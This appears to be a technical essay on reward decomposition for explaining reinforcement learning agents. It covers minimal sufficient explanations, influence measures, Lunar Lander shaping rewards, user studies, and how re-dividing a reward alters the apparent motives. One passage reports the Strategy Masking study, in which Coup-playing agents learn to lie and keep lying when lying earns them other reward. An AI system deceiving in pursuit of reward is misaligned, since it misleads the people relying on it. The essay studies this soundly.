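For the robot, d is 3. The parcel difference of 4 exceeds d, so MSX+ contains only parcels. Leaving parcels out gives v = 0, and the safety difference exceeds that, so MSX− contains only safety. The explanation therefore gives one decisive reason for route A, parcels, and one against it, safety, and leaves out the battery.

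The shortening is more useful when there are more components. A larger robot might have these differences between two routes:

| Component | Difference | In the MSX? |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 10 | Yes |
| Punctuality | 6 | Yes |
| Smooth driving | 2 | No |
| Safety | −11 | Yes |
| Quietness | −1 | No |

Here d is 12. Parcels alone come to 10, which isn't enough to outweigh it, but parcels and punctuality together come to 16. Safety alone exceeds the 10 that is left without punctuality, so the explanation is that parcels and punctuality outweighed safety.

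In the fruit task, Erwig and colleagues found that a single component was enough in the vast majority of comparisons. This is probably partly because one nearby piece of fruit can easily determine a move in that task. The figure also depends on how finely the designer divides the reward.

An RDX doesn't show when the reward will arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes how to split each component's prediction into the amount expected at each future step. *TalkToAgent* also produces a breakdown by component and time, but it does so by simulating forward from the chosen action, and it can do this even for an agent that never had separate heads. For such an agent, the breakdown may be a good forecast of what follows from the action, but the separate components cannot have played any part in choosing that action.

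### Removing a head

A minimal sufficient explanation gives reasons that would be enough for a choice, but the choice may not have depended on them. Suppose the robot has a third option, route C, which leads back to the depot and is worth 0 for parcels, 5 for safety and 12 for the battery. The RDX for A over C is (6, −4, 8). Either parcels or the battery would outweigh the disadvantage of 4, and the tie-breaking rule picks the battery because its difference is larger. The battery head, which was irrelevant to the choice between A and B, is now the only reason given for preferring A to C. But without it, the totals for A, B and C would be 7, 6 and 5, and the robot would still take A.

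A direct test is to leave a head out and see whether the choice changes. Removing head i reverses a preference for a over b exactly when Δ_i is larger than the sum of all the differences. Route A leads B by 1, and only the parcel head's difference, 4, exceeds that. Without the parcel head, B scores 24 and A scores 21. Removing the safety head increases A's lead from 1 to 4.

Removal alone would therefore not distinguish the safety head from the battery head. The safety head rates B higher, but the parcel head outweighs it. If the designer raised the weight on safety from 1 to anything above 4/3, the robot would take B. The battery head is flat, meaning it predicts the same for both routes, so no weight on it could change which one the robot prefers. Trying several weights for each head reveals this difference.

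Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, ran this kind of test on agents that play Coup, a card game of bluffing. Players hold hidden cards that allow certain actions. They can falsely claim to hold a card, but an opponent may challenge them. The reward had four components: 10 for winning, and 1 each for a successful lie, a successful challenge, and baiting an opponent into a mistaken challenge. One agent learned a head for each component but chose its actions using only the winning head, with the other three heads' weights set to 0.

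After training, Keane and colleagues varied the weight on the lying head between −5 and 5 and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies, and it won less often. With negative weights, lying fell to near zero while the win rate hardly changed.

During training, then, the lying head learned to make predictions that didn't affect the agent's choices, but it could have a large effect as soon as someone gave it a weight. Setting the weight to 0 didn't make the agent honest. Keane and colleagues suggest that the agent was already lying in the limited number of situations where this gave it an advantage, and the winning head's predictions reflect that advantage. Removing a head removes only the value of its own component, and the behaviour may continue because it earns some other reward. As with any change of weight after training, the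 heads also still predict rewards under the old policy, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent trained without that component would learn to do.

### Influence on a continuous action

Routes and card plays are separate options, but many agents choose quantities, such as how hard to turn each joint of a robot's leg. For these agents, MacGlashan and colleagues devised a measure called influence. Ideally, the influence of component i would be the distance between the action the best policy takes and the action the best policy would take if component i were left out of the reward. Measuring this would require training another agent for every component, so they make two approximations.

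The first is to keep the existing heads and ask how far the highest-valued action moves when head i is left out of the sum. Write Q_without_i for that smaller sum. The second is to replace the jump to the highest-valued action with a short step uphill. From the agent's current action ā, this step leads to ā + λ∇_a Q, where λ is a step size between 0 and 1 and ∇_a Q is the slope of the total as the action changes. Influence is the distance between the end points of the steps with and without head i:

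I_i = ‖(ā + λ∇_a Q) − (ā + λ∇_a Q_without_i)‖ = λ‖∇_a Q − ∇_a Q_without_i‖

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a list of numbers, since an action may have several dimensions. The two sums differ only by w_i Q_i, which simplifies the formula:

I_i = λ‖w_i ∇_a Q_i‖

A head's influence is the step size multiplied by the steepness of the head's weighted prediction at the action the agent takes. The other heads affect this value only by helping to determine which action the agent takes. Dividing a head's influence by the sum of all heads' influences gives its fractional influence, which is easier to compare across components.

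The second approximation can change the answer considerably. Suppose the robot is choosing its speed, a, in metres per second. The parcel head predicts 6 − (a − 2)², the safety head predicts 5 − 3(a − 1)², and the battery head predicts 20 at any speed. The total is highest at a = 1.25.

| Head | Slope at 1.25 | Best speed without this head | Change in best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
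| Safety | −1.5 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Battery | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

Safety matters three times as much as parcels when judged by how far the best speed moves, but the two have the same influence when judged by slope, 0.15 each if λ is 0.1. The total slope is zero at the top of a smooth hill, so the heads' slopes must cancel. If only two heads have any slope, theirs must therefore be equal and opposite, whatever the numbers.

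With more heads, none can have more than half of the fractional influence at such a peak, because the other heads' slopes must together cancel its own. A larger share means the agent isn't at the peak of the summed heads. It may be at a limit, such as a motor already at full power, or the actor may not have learned to reach the peak. Soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions can also keep it away. Influence is therefore a better guide to which heads would favor or oppose a small change in the action than to how much each head matters for the action as a whole.

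### Why a head can have little influence

MacGlashan and colleagues give an example with two ways for a component to have low influence. One component contributes a large value that is nearly the same for every action, like the robot's battery head. Another peaks at one action, but a stronger component outweighs it and leads the agent to choose a different one. By the slope formula, this second component has low influence only if its prediction is also fairly level around the action the agent takes.

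A component that is outweighed in one state can decide the choice in another. Safety, for example, would decide it at a junction where the quicker route gained only 2 units of parcel reward. Someone who judged the safety head by the original junction alone would miss this.

A head that is flat in one situation can determine the choice in another. If the robot's battery were nearly empty and only route B passed a charger, the battery head might predict 5 for A and 20 for B, a difference large enough to outweigh the other heads.

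A head may also be flat because of what the agent does later. A component Q-value includes everything the policy does after the first action. A robot that always detours to a charger in time will have a well-charged battery whichever route it takes now, so its battery head will predict about the same value for each route. The prediction is flat because the robot reliably charges itself, so it would be wrong to conclude that the robot is indifferent to its battery. Low influence shows that a component makes little difference to the present choice, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent pursues that component over a longer period.

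### Landing and walking

In Lunar Lander, the smaller reward terms, such as those for staying upright and moving slowly, are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards almost entirely determined the choices of their drQ and drSARSA agents.

In a typical state near the landing pad, the researchers compared firing the main engine with doing nothing. They expected the crash penalty to be the main concern, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad dominated the minimal sufficient explanation. The same was generally true at other points in the flight. They considered this important for designers, who ultimately care about landing, not the shaping rewards. The result is also puzzling because a common type of shaping reward should cancel out when comparing two actions.

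MacGlashan and colleagues found much the same with a different learning method, SAC-D, and a different measure, fractional influence, which they averaged over ten training runs. The shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent might rely on them too much. The landing reward had little influence on decisions early in training, when the agent had hardly ever earned it. The crash penalty's influence started high and then declined. Several other components never had much influence, and the researchers suggest that these may be unnecessary or need more attention.

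Both teams' agents learned to land reliably, so landing and crashing must still have affected their choices. A single moment of thrust rarely decides whether a skilled pilot crashes, because the pilot can soon correct it. A skilled agent's crash head should therefore give nearly the same value to every action for most of the flight, even though thrust immediately changes the craft's speed and angle. This would explain why the crash penalty's influence fell as the agents improved, but neither team tested the explanation.

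The heads can also meet the condition of use but fail the condition of accuracy, determining a choice while predicting its consequences wrongly. The HRA agent in Lunar Lander never learned to land, and crashed by tipping over or flying out of the frame. Before one crash, its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because it expected smaller penalties for fuel, speed and instability. This correctly explains how the sum produced the action, since the agent acts on exactly those numbers, but it is an unreliable forecast for the same reason as in Cliffworld.

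Influence can be more informative when one follows it over time. The harder version of Bipedal Walker rewards moving forward, penalizes falling, and has smaller terms for effort and head movement. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the fractional influence during one run of a trained agent. The forward component dominated the falling penalty except at two points. The falling penalty first became dominant when the walker was in danger of falling into a pit, but the forward component took over again once the walker had steadied itself. The later switch happened when the walker got stuck in front of an obstacle. The falling penalty then remained dominant, which the researchers read as a preference for standing over falling when the agent can't advance.

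The first episode shows a head that ordinarily has little influence but has a great deal in an emergency. The second is harder to interpret because fractional influence measures a head's share of the total. If no action moves the walker forward, the forward head goes flat, and the falling penalty's share rises even if its own slope stays the same. The unscaled influence would show whether the falling penalty's slope had changed.

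The best evidence that influence can identify a real cause comes from a change that MacGlashan and colleagues made to training based on their influence measurements. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than the forward reward, and the agents often stood still. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, since an untrained walker falls far more often than it makes progress. They raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to nearly 1 over the first million training steps. Across ten runs, agents trained this way made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 steps than agents with a constant weight, and the forward component had the most influence from early on.

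### What people learn from the explanations

Several research groups have tested whether explanations based on separate rewards help people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without training in AI studied an agent playing a simplified strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted which of four map areas the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, a second saw bars showing the predicted reward for each of six components, a third saw maps of which parts of the input affected those predictions, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

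Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw none. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). People's success at predicting the agent's choices varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. At three decision points, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. At another, everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted wrongly.

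Only the reward bars showed that the agent often predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forces, even when it was attacking an enemy. This was odd because the agent appeared never to attack friends unless it had no other option. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues traced the predictions to the Sarsa learning rule, which had trained the heads to account for the random attacks that the agent made while exploring.

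The highest-scoring description in the study shows how easily people can infer a motive from such numbers. Its writer described the agent as "worried about damaging its allies" and concluded that it attacked the largest bases to take the most damage, because its own destruction would benefit its allies in the long run. The writer read the bars intelligently, but the heavy penalties came largely from random moves that the agent no longer made, so they are poor evidence that it was willing to sacrifice itself.

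*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) asked more directly about priorities. Participants compared pairs of reward components, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and judged which the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people took part in a study of simulated motorway driving and 159 in one of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Some saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos without bars. The scenes came either from an ordinary sample of the agent's play or from moments when its choice of action mattered most.

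Reward bars significantly improved the share of correct answers in both studies. Showing people important moments instead of ordinary ones helped on its own only in Ms. Pac-Man. For a driving agent that earned a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars at important moments were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with ordinary scenes and 18% for videos of ordinary scenes. Confidence and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups in the driving study, so people's impressions were a poor guide to which explanation worked.

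In the driving study, the correct answer about an agent's priorities was the order of the rewards its designers had set. This wouldn't work in Ms. Pac-Man, because there are so many ordinary pills that an agent may concentrate on them even though each is worth much less than a ghost. Septon and colleagues therefore decided what each agent preferred by watching its Q-values and actions over several full games. Participants with reward bars saw some of the same kind of evidence that the researchers had used to set the answers.

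The Ms. Pac-Man bars also showed only the action the agent had chosen, so nobody could subtract one action's values from another's. One participant wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills" because ghosts made up only a small part of it. By the same reasoning, the battery would be the delivery robot's top priority at the junction. The agents also used HRA, so each bar showed the reward predicted for an agent devoted to one component. The study provides good evidence that people can read such bars, but much weaker evidence that the bars reveal what the agents pursue.

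*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment with four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One was trained to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible, a goal few people would guess. The researchers asked 100 people to identify the agents' goals from four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

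| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Predicted reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the image that most affected the next action | 22.5% |

None of these explanations divided the reward into components, but the second is similar because it divides the same prediction by time. It worked well only for the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. Towers and colleagues also found that participants were often overconfident and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy.

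These studies measure whether people can describe an agent, predict its next action or identify the reward that trained it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), who discuss how to design such tests in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, say they know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" sub-goal, meaning what it is trying to do over its next handful of actions. For the overall goal, Towers and colleagues use the reward function from training as the correct answer. Someone who watched Langosco and colleagues' coin-game agent run past the coin could rightly say that it was heading for the end of the level, but in such a test that answer would count as wrong.

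## What happens to the reading if the same total reward is divided differently?

Researchers have divided what is essentially one Lunar Lander reward in at least three ways. Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a multi-objective version, has four components: one for landing or crashing, one for all the shaping rewards together, and one for each kind of engine. Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight, and MacGlashan and colleagues used nine because they counted the two legs separately. Since the components add up to the same total, the best way to fly the lander is the same under all three divisions. But someone who equates reward components with motives would count four, eight or nine motives in the same agent, depending on the division.

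Merging and splitting components are mild changes, but other divisions of the same total can reverse the apparent reason for a choice or make a conflict between two motives disappear. All these changes bear on the condition called division, which is that the designer's choice of components is not arbitrary.

### How much freedom the designer has

Write the components as a list R = (R_1, …, R_n) and the weights as w = (w_1, …, w_n), so that the total reward is w·R = Σ w_i R_i. A designer can make new components by mixing the old ones in fixed proportions:

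R′ = MR, which means R′_i = Σ_j M_ij R_j

Here M is a matrix, a square table of numbers. Suppose M is invertible, so that another matrix, M^(−1), undoes the mixing. The designer then sets the new weights to w′ = M^(−T)w, where M^(−T) is M^(−1) with its rows and columns swapped. The total stays the same:

w′·R′ = (M^(−T)w)·(MR) = w·(M^(−1)MR) = w·R

The simplest case is a change of units. If the designer doubles the parcel component and halves its weight, the parcel head's predictions double but nothing else changes. In a stranger case, the designer starts with parcels and safety, each with weight 1, and replaces them with "parcels plus safety" and "safety". The formula gives the new components weights of 1 and 0. The designer could then truthfully report that the safety component has no weight, although the robot is as careful as before.

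Many designers give every component a weight of 1. For the weights to stay at 1, each column of M must add up to one, because

Σ_i R′_i = Σ_i Σ_j M_ij R_j = Σ_j (Σ_i M_ij) R_j

and the right-hand side equals Σ_j R_j for all possible rewards only if every bracket is 1. In other words, the designer can share out each old component among the new ones in any proportions, including negative ones, as long as the shares add up to the whole.

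A rotation of the reward is a special case of such a change, though people sometimes use the term for all of them. It turns the list of components, treated as an arrow in space, without changing its length. The inverse of a rotation matrix is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so M^(−T) = M and the weights rotate with the components, giving w′ = Mw. Three equal weights therefore stay equal only if the axis of rotation is the arrow (1, 1, 1). The designer can turn the components about this axis by any angle. With two components, any rotation that changes anything moves every arrow, so continuous rotations that keep equal weights need at least three components.

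Mixing is still only part of the freedom. Take any function g(s,a) of the state and action, add it to one component and subtract it from another:

R′_1 = R_1 + g, R′_2 = R_2 − g

The total doesn't change, whatever g is. (With unequal weights, the designer adds g/w_1 and subtracts g/w_2.) Unlike a mixture of the old components, g can introduce something that played no part in the original reward. Suppose g is 10 whenever the delivery robot passes a red door. The first component then rewards parcels and red doors, while the second rewards safety and penalizes red doors. If route A passes one red door straight away and route B passes none, the differences between the routes go from (4, −3, 0) to (14, −13, 0). Someone reading these as motives would conclude that the robot both wants to pass red doors and wants to avoid them, even though its behaviour doesn't depend on the doors.

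Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, note that any reinforcement learning problem has "an endless array of different decompositions", many of them uninteresting. One of their two examples gives each of n components an equal share of the total, and the other puts the whole total into one component and leaves the rest at zero. Both are valid divisions, although they discard information that no matrix can recover.

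### The heads follow the components

A new division would be easy to dismiss if its value heads were less accurate. They aren't, because exact heads change in the same way as the components. The linearity of expectation, which makes the heads add up, also lets the constants M_ij move outside the average. For any policy π:

Q′_i^π(s,a) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_j M_ij R_j(s_t,a_t)] = Σ_j M_ij Q_j^π(s,a), or Q′ = MQ

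Adding g to the first reward component and subtracting it from the second works similarly. If G^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of g after action a, the first head becomes Q_1 + G^π and the second becomes Q_2 − G^π. Because the robot will pass a red door, the first head rises by 10 and the second falls by 10.

Each way of dividing the reward therefore has its own set of perfectly accurate value heads for the same policy. A tester who sends the robot down both routes and adds up the reward from each component will find every set correct.

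The heads also can't reveal which division is the right one, because they contain the division that the designer fed in. If V_i^π(s) is the value of state s for component i, each head obeys

R_i(s,a) = Q_i^π(s,a) − γE[V_i^π(s′)]

so anyone who knows the exact head, the policy and the way the world responds to actions can work back to the component. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. A policy's Q-function determines the reward except for one kind of change: when an action can lead to several next states, reward can move between those outcomes if the average stays the same. Applied to one head, the result means that the head pins down its own component almost completely. It contains no information about whether someone should have chosen that component.

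### One robot, several explanations

A half-turn about the axis (1, 1, 1) replaces each of three components with two-thirds of the total minus the old component:

R′_i = (2/3)(R_1 + R_2 + R_3) − R_i

Each column of the matrix contains −1/3 once and 2/3 twice, so it sums to one and the total is unchanged. Each new head equals two-thirds of the total minus the old head. For route A, two-thirds of 27 is 18, so the heads change from (6, 1, 20) to (12, 17, −2). For route B, two-thirds of 26 is about 17.33. The table compares this division with the original and with Grimm and Singh's two examples.

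| Division | Heads for A | Heads for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels, safety, battery | 6, 1, 20 | 2, 4, 20 | 4, −3, 0 |
| Half-turn | 12, 17, −2 | 15.33, 13.33, −2.67 | −3.33, 3.67, 0.67 |
| Equal shares | 9, 9, 9 | 8.67, 8.67, 8.67 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Everything in the first component | 27, 0, 0 | 26, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

In every row, A scores 27, B scores 26 and the robot takes A.

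In the original division, the minimal sufficient explanation is that the first component outweighed the second. After the half-turn, the second outweighs the first. Anyone who kept the old labels would conclude that the robot chose A for safety and gave up some parcel reward. That would be wrong, because the new second component is two-thirds of the parcel reward plus two-thirds of the battery reward minus one-third of the safety reward, and it favors A largely because A is better for parcels. But no one could detect the mistake from the numbers. The battery, which was irrelevant to the original comparison, also seems to be a small reason for A, because the third component now contains some parcel and safety reward.

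No rotation can remove the robot's trade-off altogether, because rotations preserve the sum of the squared differences. That sum is 4² + (−3)² = 25 before the half-turn and 13.44 + 11.11 + 0.44 = 25 after it, allowing for rounding. If none of the three differences were negative and they added up to 1, their squares could add up to at most 1.

A more general mixture can. Leave out the battery, which doesn't affect the choice, and use

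M = [[0.875, 1], [0.125, 0]]

The first new component is seven-eighths of the parcel reward plus all of the safety reward. The second is the remaining eighth of the parcel reward. The new components add up to the same total reward as the original ones, and the original components can be recovered from them.

| Route | Old heads | New heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1 | 6.25, 0.75 | 7 |
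| B | 2, 4 | 5.75, 0.25 | 6 |
| A minus B | 4, −3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

Both components now favor A, so there is no longer a trade-off. Under the original division, the same agent gave up 3 units of safety by making the same choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues treat the minimal sufficient explanation as empty when every difference is positive, which they take to indicate that the agent believes one action dominates the other "in all respects."

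Whenever two actions have different totals, some reversible mixture turns the differences between their component values into any other list with the same sum, such as (1000, −999). But the same matrix has to apply in every state, so this mixture doesn't remove trade-offs everywhere. At the junction where the quicker route gains 2 for parcels and loses 3 for safety, the new differences are (−1.25, 0.25), which is still a trade-off. Equal shares remove trade-offs everywhere, because all heads then rank the actions in the same order.

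### Influence changes too

Influence depends on the slope of each value head, and dividing the same total reward differently can change those slopes, so a reading based on influence may be no safer than one based on a list of differences.

In the earlier example of the robot choosing its speed, the slopes of the parcel, safety and battery heads are 1.5, −1.5 and 0 at the best speed, 1.25 metres per second. With a step size of 0.1, the influences are 0.15, 0.15 and 0. Let g be c times the robot's speed at this point on the route, and zero everywhere else. Adding g to the parcel component and subtracting it from the safety component changes their slopes to 1.5 + c and −1.5 − c. If c is 100, the parcel and safety influences each rise from 0.15 to 10.15, and they grow without limit as c increases. The summed slope stays at zero, so the robot drives at the same speed.

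This change doesn't affect fractional influence, each component's share of the total, because both shares stay at 50%. Other changes can shift the shares, as the next table shows when the designer subtracts g from the battery component instead.

| c | Slopes (parcels, safety, battery) | Fractional influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5, −1.5, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| −1.5 | 0, −1.5, 1.5 | 0%, 50%, 50% |
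| 100 | 101.5, −1.5, −100 | 50%, 0.7%, 49.3% |

The safety component is the same in all three rows, but its share falls from half to less than 1%. In the second row, the parcel component appears to have no influence.

Even a natural regrouping of the rewards can change the reading. Suppose a lander's slopes are 3 for velocity, −2 for position and −1 for fuel. If velocity and position have separate heads, these two shaping rewards account for five-sixths of the influence. If they have a single head, as in the Farama Foundation's version, their slopes partly cancel, leaving 1, and they account for only half. So when shaping appears to dominate, part of the reason may be that the designer gave it more heads.

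Testing a head's importance by leaving it out has the same weakness. Under the original division, removing the parcel head makes the robot switch to route B. Under the two-component division without a trade-off, removing either head still leaves route A ahead by 0.5, so neither head seems necessary. The test correctly measures the effect of removing a particular component from the sum, but the designer chooses the components.

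### When the division changes the agent

So far the policy has stayed the same while the division changed. Whether this holds during learning depends on the training rule.

In drQ it does, at least when the agent stores a separate number for every state and action. If two such agents start with heads related by Q′ = MQ, they compute the same totals and so pick the same best next action, a⁺. The new target is then M times the old one:

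R′ + γQ′(s′,a⁺) = M(R + γQ(s′,a⁺))

The heads remain related by M after every update, and the agents make the same choices throughout, given the same random moves.

Under HRA, by contrast, the sum of the targets depends on how the reward is divided, because each head uses the next action with the highest value for its own component. In the earlier example, the robot had just earned 1 unit of parcel reward and could turn left for (5, 0) or right for (1, 6), and HRA's targets added up to 10.9. The two-component mixture above changes those final rewards to (4.375, 0.625) for left and (6.875, 0.125) for right, and the targets then add up to only 7.75. With everything in one component, HRA becomes ordinary Q-learning and its target is 7.3, the same as drQ's sum under any division. An HRA agent can therefore behave differently when its designer divides the same total reward differently.

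The twin critics of soft actor-critic can cause a similar problem. One copy predicted (6, 1) and the other (3, 5), so taking the lower prediction for each head gives a total of 4. Under the new division, the copies predicted (6.25, 0.75) and (7.625, 0.375), and the total becomes 6.625. SAC-D instead uses all the heads from the copy with the lower total. This gives 7 under both divisions, because the total of each copy doesn't depend on how the reward is divided.

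With neural networks, behaviour can also depend on how the reward is divided, because some predictions are harder to learn than others. If one head's reward included 1,000 for every red door and another's included −1,000, the two terms would cancel in the total, but the summed value would be a small difference between two large, error-prone predictions. The claim that all divisions produce the same behaviour is therefore only approximate for learned heads, though it is exact for correct ones.

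### Shaping changes the total instead

It is easy to confuse total-preserving changes with potential-based shaping, which also leaves the best policy alone but does change the total. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add shaping rewards safely. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ(s), such as a measure of closeness to the goal, and adds

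F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Whatever potential the designer picks, the best policy stays best. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may change it.

If the shaping reward has its own head, that head's exact value is easy to work out. Start in state s_0 and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] = Σ_t γ^(t+1) Φ(s_(t+1)) − Σ_t γ^t Φ(s_t) = −Φ(s_0)

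Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the head equals −Φ(s) for every action and every policy. For an endless run, this holds if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the run can end, Φ must be zero in the final state. Skalse and colleagues prove that the whole Q-function also shifts by −Φ(s), which leaves every advantage unchanged.

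Suppose the robot's junction has a potential of 8. Route A passes a place with potential 10, route B passes a place with potential 5, and both then end at potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards on A are 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1 and then −10, which sum to 1 − 9 = −8 after discounting. On B they are −3.5 and then −5, which sum to −3.5 − 4.5 = −8. Both totals fall by 8, to 19 for A and 18 for B, so A still leads by 1. An exact shaping head therefore shows no difference between the routes, and its influence is zero.

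Shaping is useful during learning, before the head has reached its exact value. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two agents' Q-values change by the same amount at every update. For example, let Φ be 5 in the current state and 10 in the next, with γ = 0.9, no other reward and all other starting values at zero. The shaped agent's error is its shaping reward, 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. The other agent's error is also 4, because it predicts 5 now and 10 next. Within a state, the agents' Q-values always differ by the same amount for every action, so any rule that depends only on differences between actions leads both agents to choose alike.

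An agent's initial Q-values matter a great deal in practice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers the ideal potential, which is the value of each state under the best policy. The shaped reward is then zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so it identifies the best action directly. But an agent can exploit this immediately only if its Q-values start slightly below zero, so that the first good action it tries gets the highest Q-value. A shaping head can therefore strongly influence an agent while it is learning, yet have no effect on its choices once the head is exact.

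Combining the two ideas gives a change that preserves the total reward and that no comparison of actions can detect. If the designer adds F to one component and subtracts it from another, the first head changes by −Φ(s) and the second by +Φ(s), equally for all actions. The battery head could predict −2,000 for both routes instead of 20 without changing any difference or influence.

### Why the lander's shaping heads don't cancel

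This makes it puzzling that both teams working on Lunar Lander found that shaping rewards had so much effect on their agents' choices. The source code offers a partial answer. In *lunar_lander.py*, the potential is

Φ = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × |angle| + 10 for each leg on the ground

with distance and speed in the program's own scaled units. At each step, the code adds the new potential minus the old one, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). There is no γ in front of the first term, but both teams trained their agents with γ = 0.99.

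Leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to every shaping reward, so for an endless run the exact head becomes

−Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Φ(s_(t+1))

The first part still cancels when comparing two actions, but the second part depends on where each action leads. The factors (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1, so this part is a weighted average of future potentials. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.9, the shaping heads become −8 + 0.1 × 10 = −7 for A and −8 + 0.1 × 5 = −7.5 for B, a difference of 0.5. If B passed a place with potential 25 instead of 5, its head would be −5.5 and its total 20.5, compared with 20 for A, so the robot would choose B. Undiscounted shaping can therefore change the best policy of an agent that discounts.

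With γ = 0.99, the leftover is only 1% of each future potential, but it accumulates. The simulation runs at 50 steps per second, so about 63% of the discount weight falls within the next two seconds, when a burst of thrust still affects the craft's speed and angle. The masses and forces in the code imply that firing the main engine for one step raises the potential of an upright, falling craft by roughly 5 points compared with doing nothing. If that advantage lasted 20 steps and then disappeared, the shaping heads' combined estimate would be higher for firing by 5 × (1 − 0.99^20), or about 0.9, while the fuel penalty for that step is 0.3. With γ in its proper place, the shaping difference would be zero.

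The end of a flight adds another leftover, because the potential the craft has built up is never cancelled. Exact shaping would cancel it in the last shaping reward by setting the final potential to zero. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation describes the 100 points for landing or crashing as an additional reward, but in the code they replace the last step's entire reward, including its shaping. The potential from just before the end therefore remains. It is about 20 for a craft resting on the pad with both legs down, and about −80 for one that hits the ground beside the pad's centre at a scaled speed of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.3 radians. This 100-point gap, before discounting, is half the gap between the landing bonus and the crash penalty, so the shaping heads partly predict how well the flight will end.

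Both details help explain why the shaping heads don't cancel. They apply to each shaping component separately, because position, speed, angle and legs each have their own part of the potential. It's unclear how much of the measured dominance comes from the missing γ, from the endings or from errors in the networks. Juozapaitis and colleagues also modified the simulator slightly, so its endings may have worked differently. Training again with γ restored and the final potential set to zero would test the explanation directly. Any remaining influence from the shaping heads would then come from incomplete learning.

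### What remains true under every division

A defender of value heads can reply that dividing the reward differently doesn't make any explanation false. Route A is still worth 4 more than route B in parcel reward after the half-turn, and it is also worth 3.33 less in the new first component. These statements describe different quantities, and anyone who knows M can calculate one list from the other. A shop can likewise sort the same sales by product or by region, and both sets of accounts will be correct.

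This is a good reply, and it is enough for most uses of reward decomposition. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes the designer splitting the reward into terms "with semantic meaning" before training. If a customer wants to know how a choice affected parcels and pedestrians, those are the right components, and a mixture that hides the trade-off is a bad answer. Septon and colleagues write that component Q-values can expose the types of reward that affect an agent's behaviour, which is reasonable if it means the types someone has chosen.

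The ambiguity does harm when someone takes the reward components to be the agent's actual motives. The original division suggests that the robot gives up some safety for parcels. The two-component mixture suggests that it has no conflict at this junction, and the undivided reward suggests that it has a single motive. These lists can't all be correct if motives are facts about the robot and not about how its designer divided the reward. The total reward, the policy and the accuracy of the heads are the same in each case, so none of them can settle which list is right. Behaviour alone doesn't settle it either, because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out, there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. Choosing among the lists requires some further reason to prefer one division.

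For a given policy, all divisions of the same total agree on the following:

- the total reward for each action in each state
- the total Q-value of each action, such as 27 for A and 26 for B
- the difference between two actions' totals, and so which action is better and by how much
- how the total changes with a small change in a continuous action
- which policies are best for the total reward

Readings from different divisions of the same total reward can disagree on the number of components, whether a component counts for or against an action, how much influence it has, and whether there is a trade-off at all. When the divisions are reversible mixtures of one another, if every head rates two actions equally under one division, every head also rates them equally under the others. Adding an arbitrary g to one component and subtracting it from another can break even these ties. For example,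 if g depends on passing a red door, two routes that are identical in parcels, safety and battery will differ in two heads when only one route passes the door.

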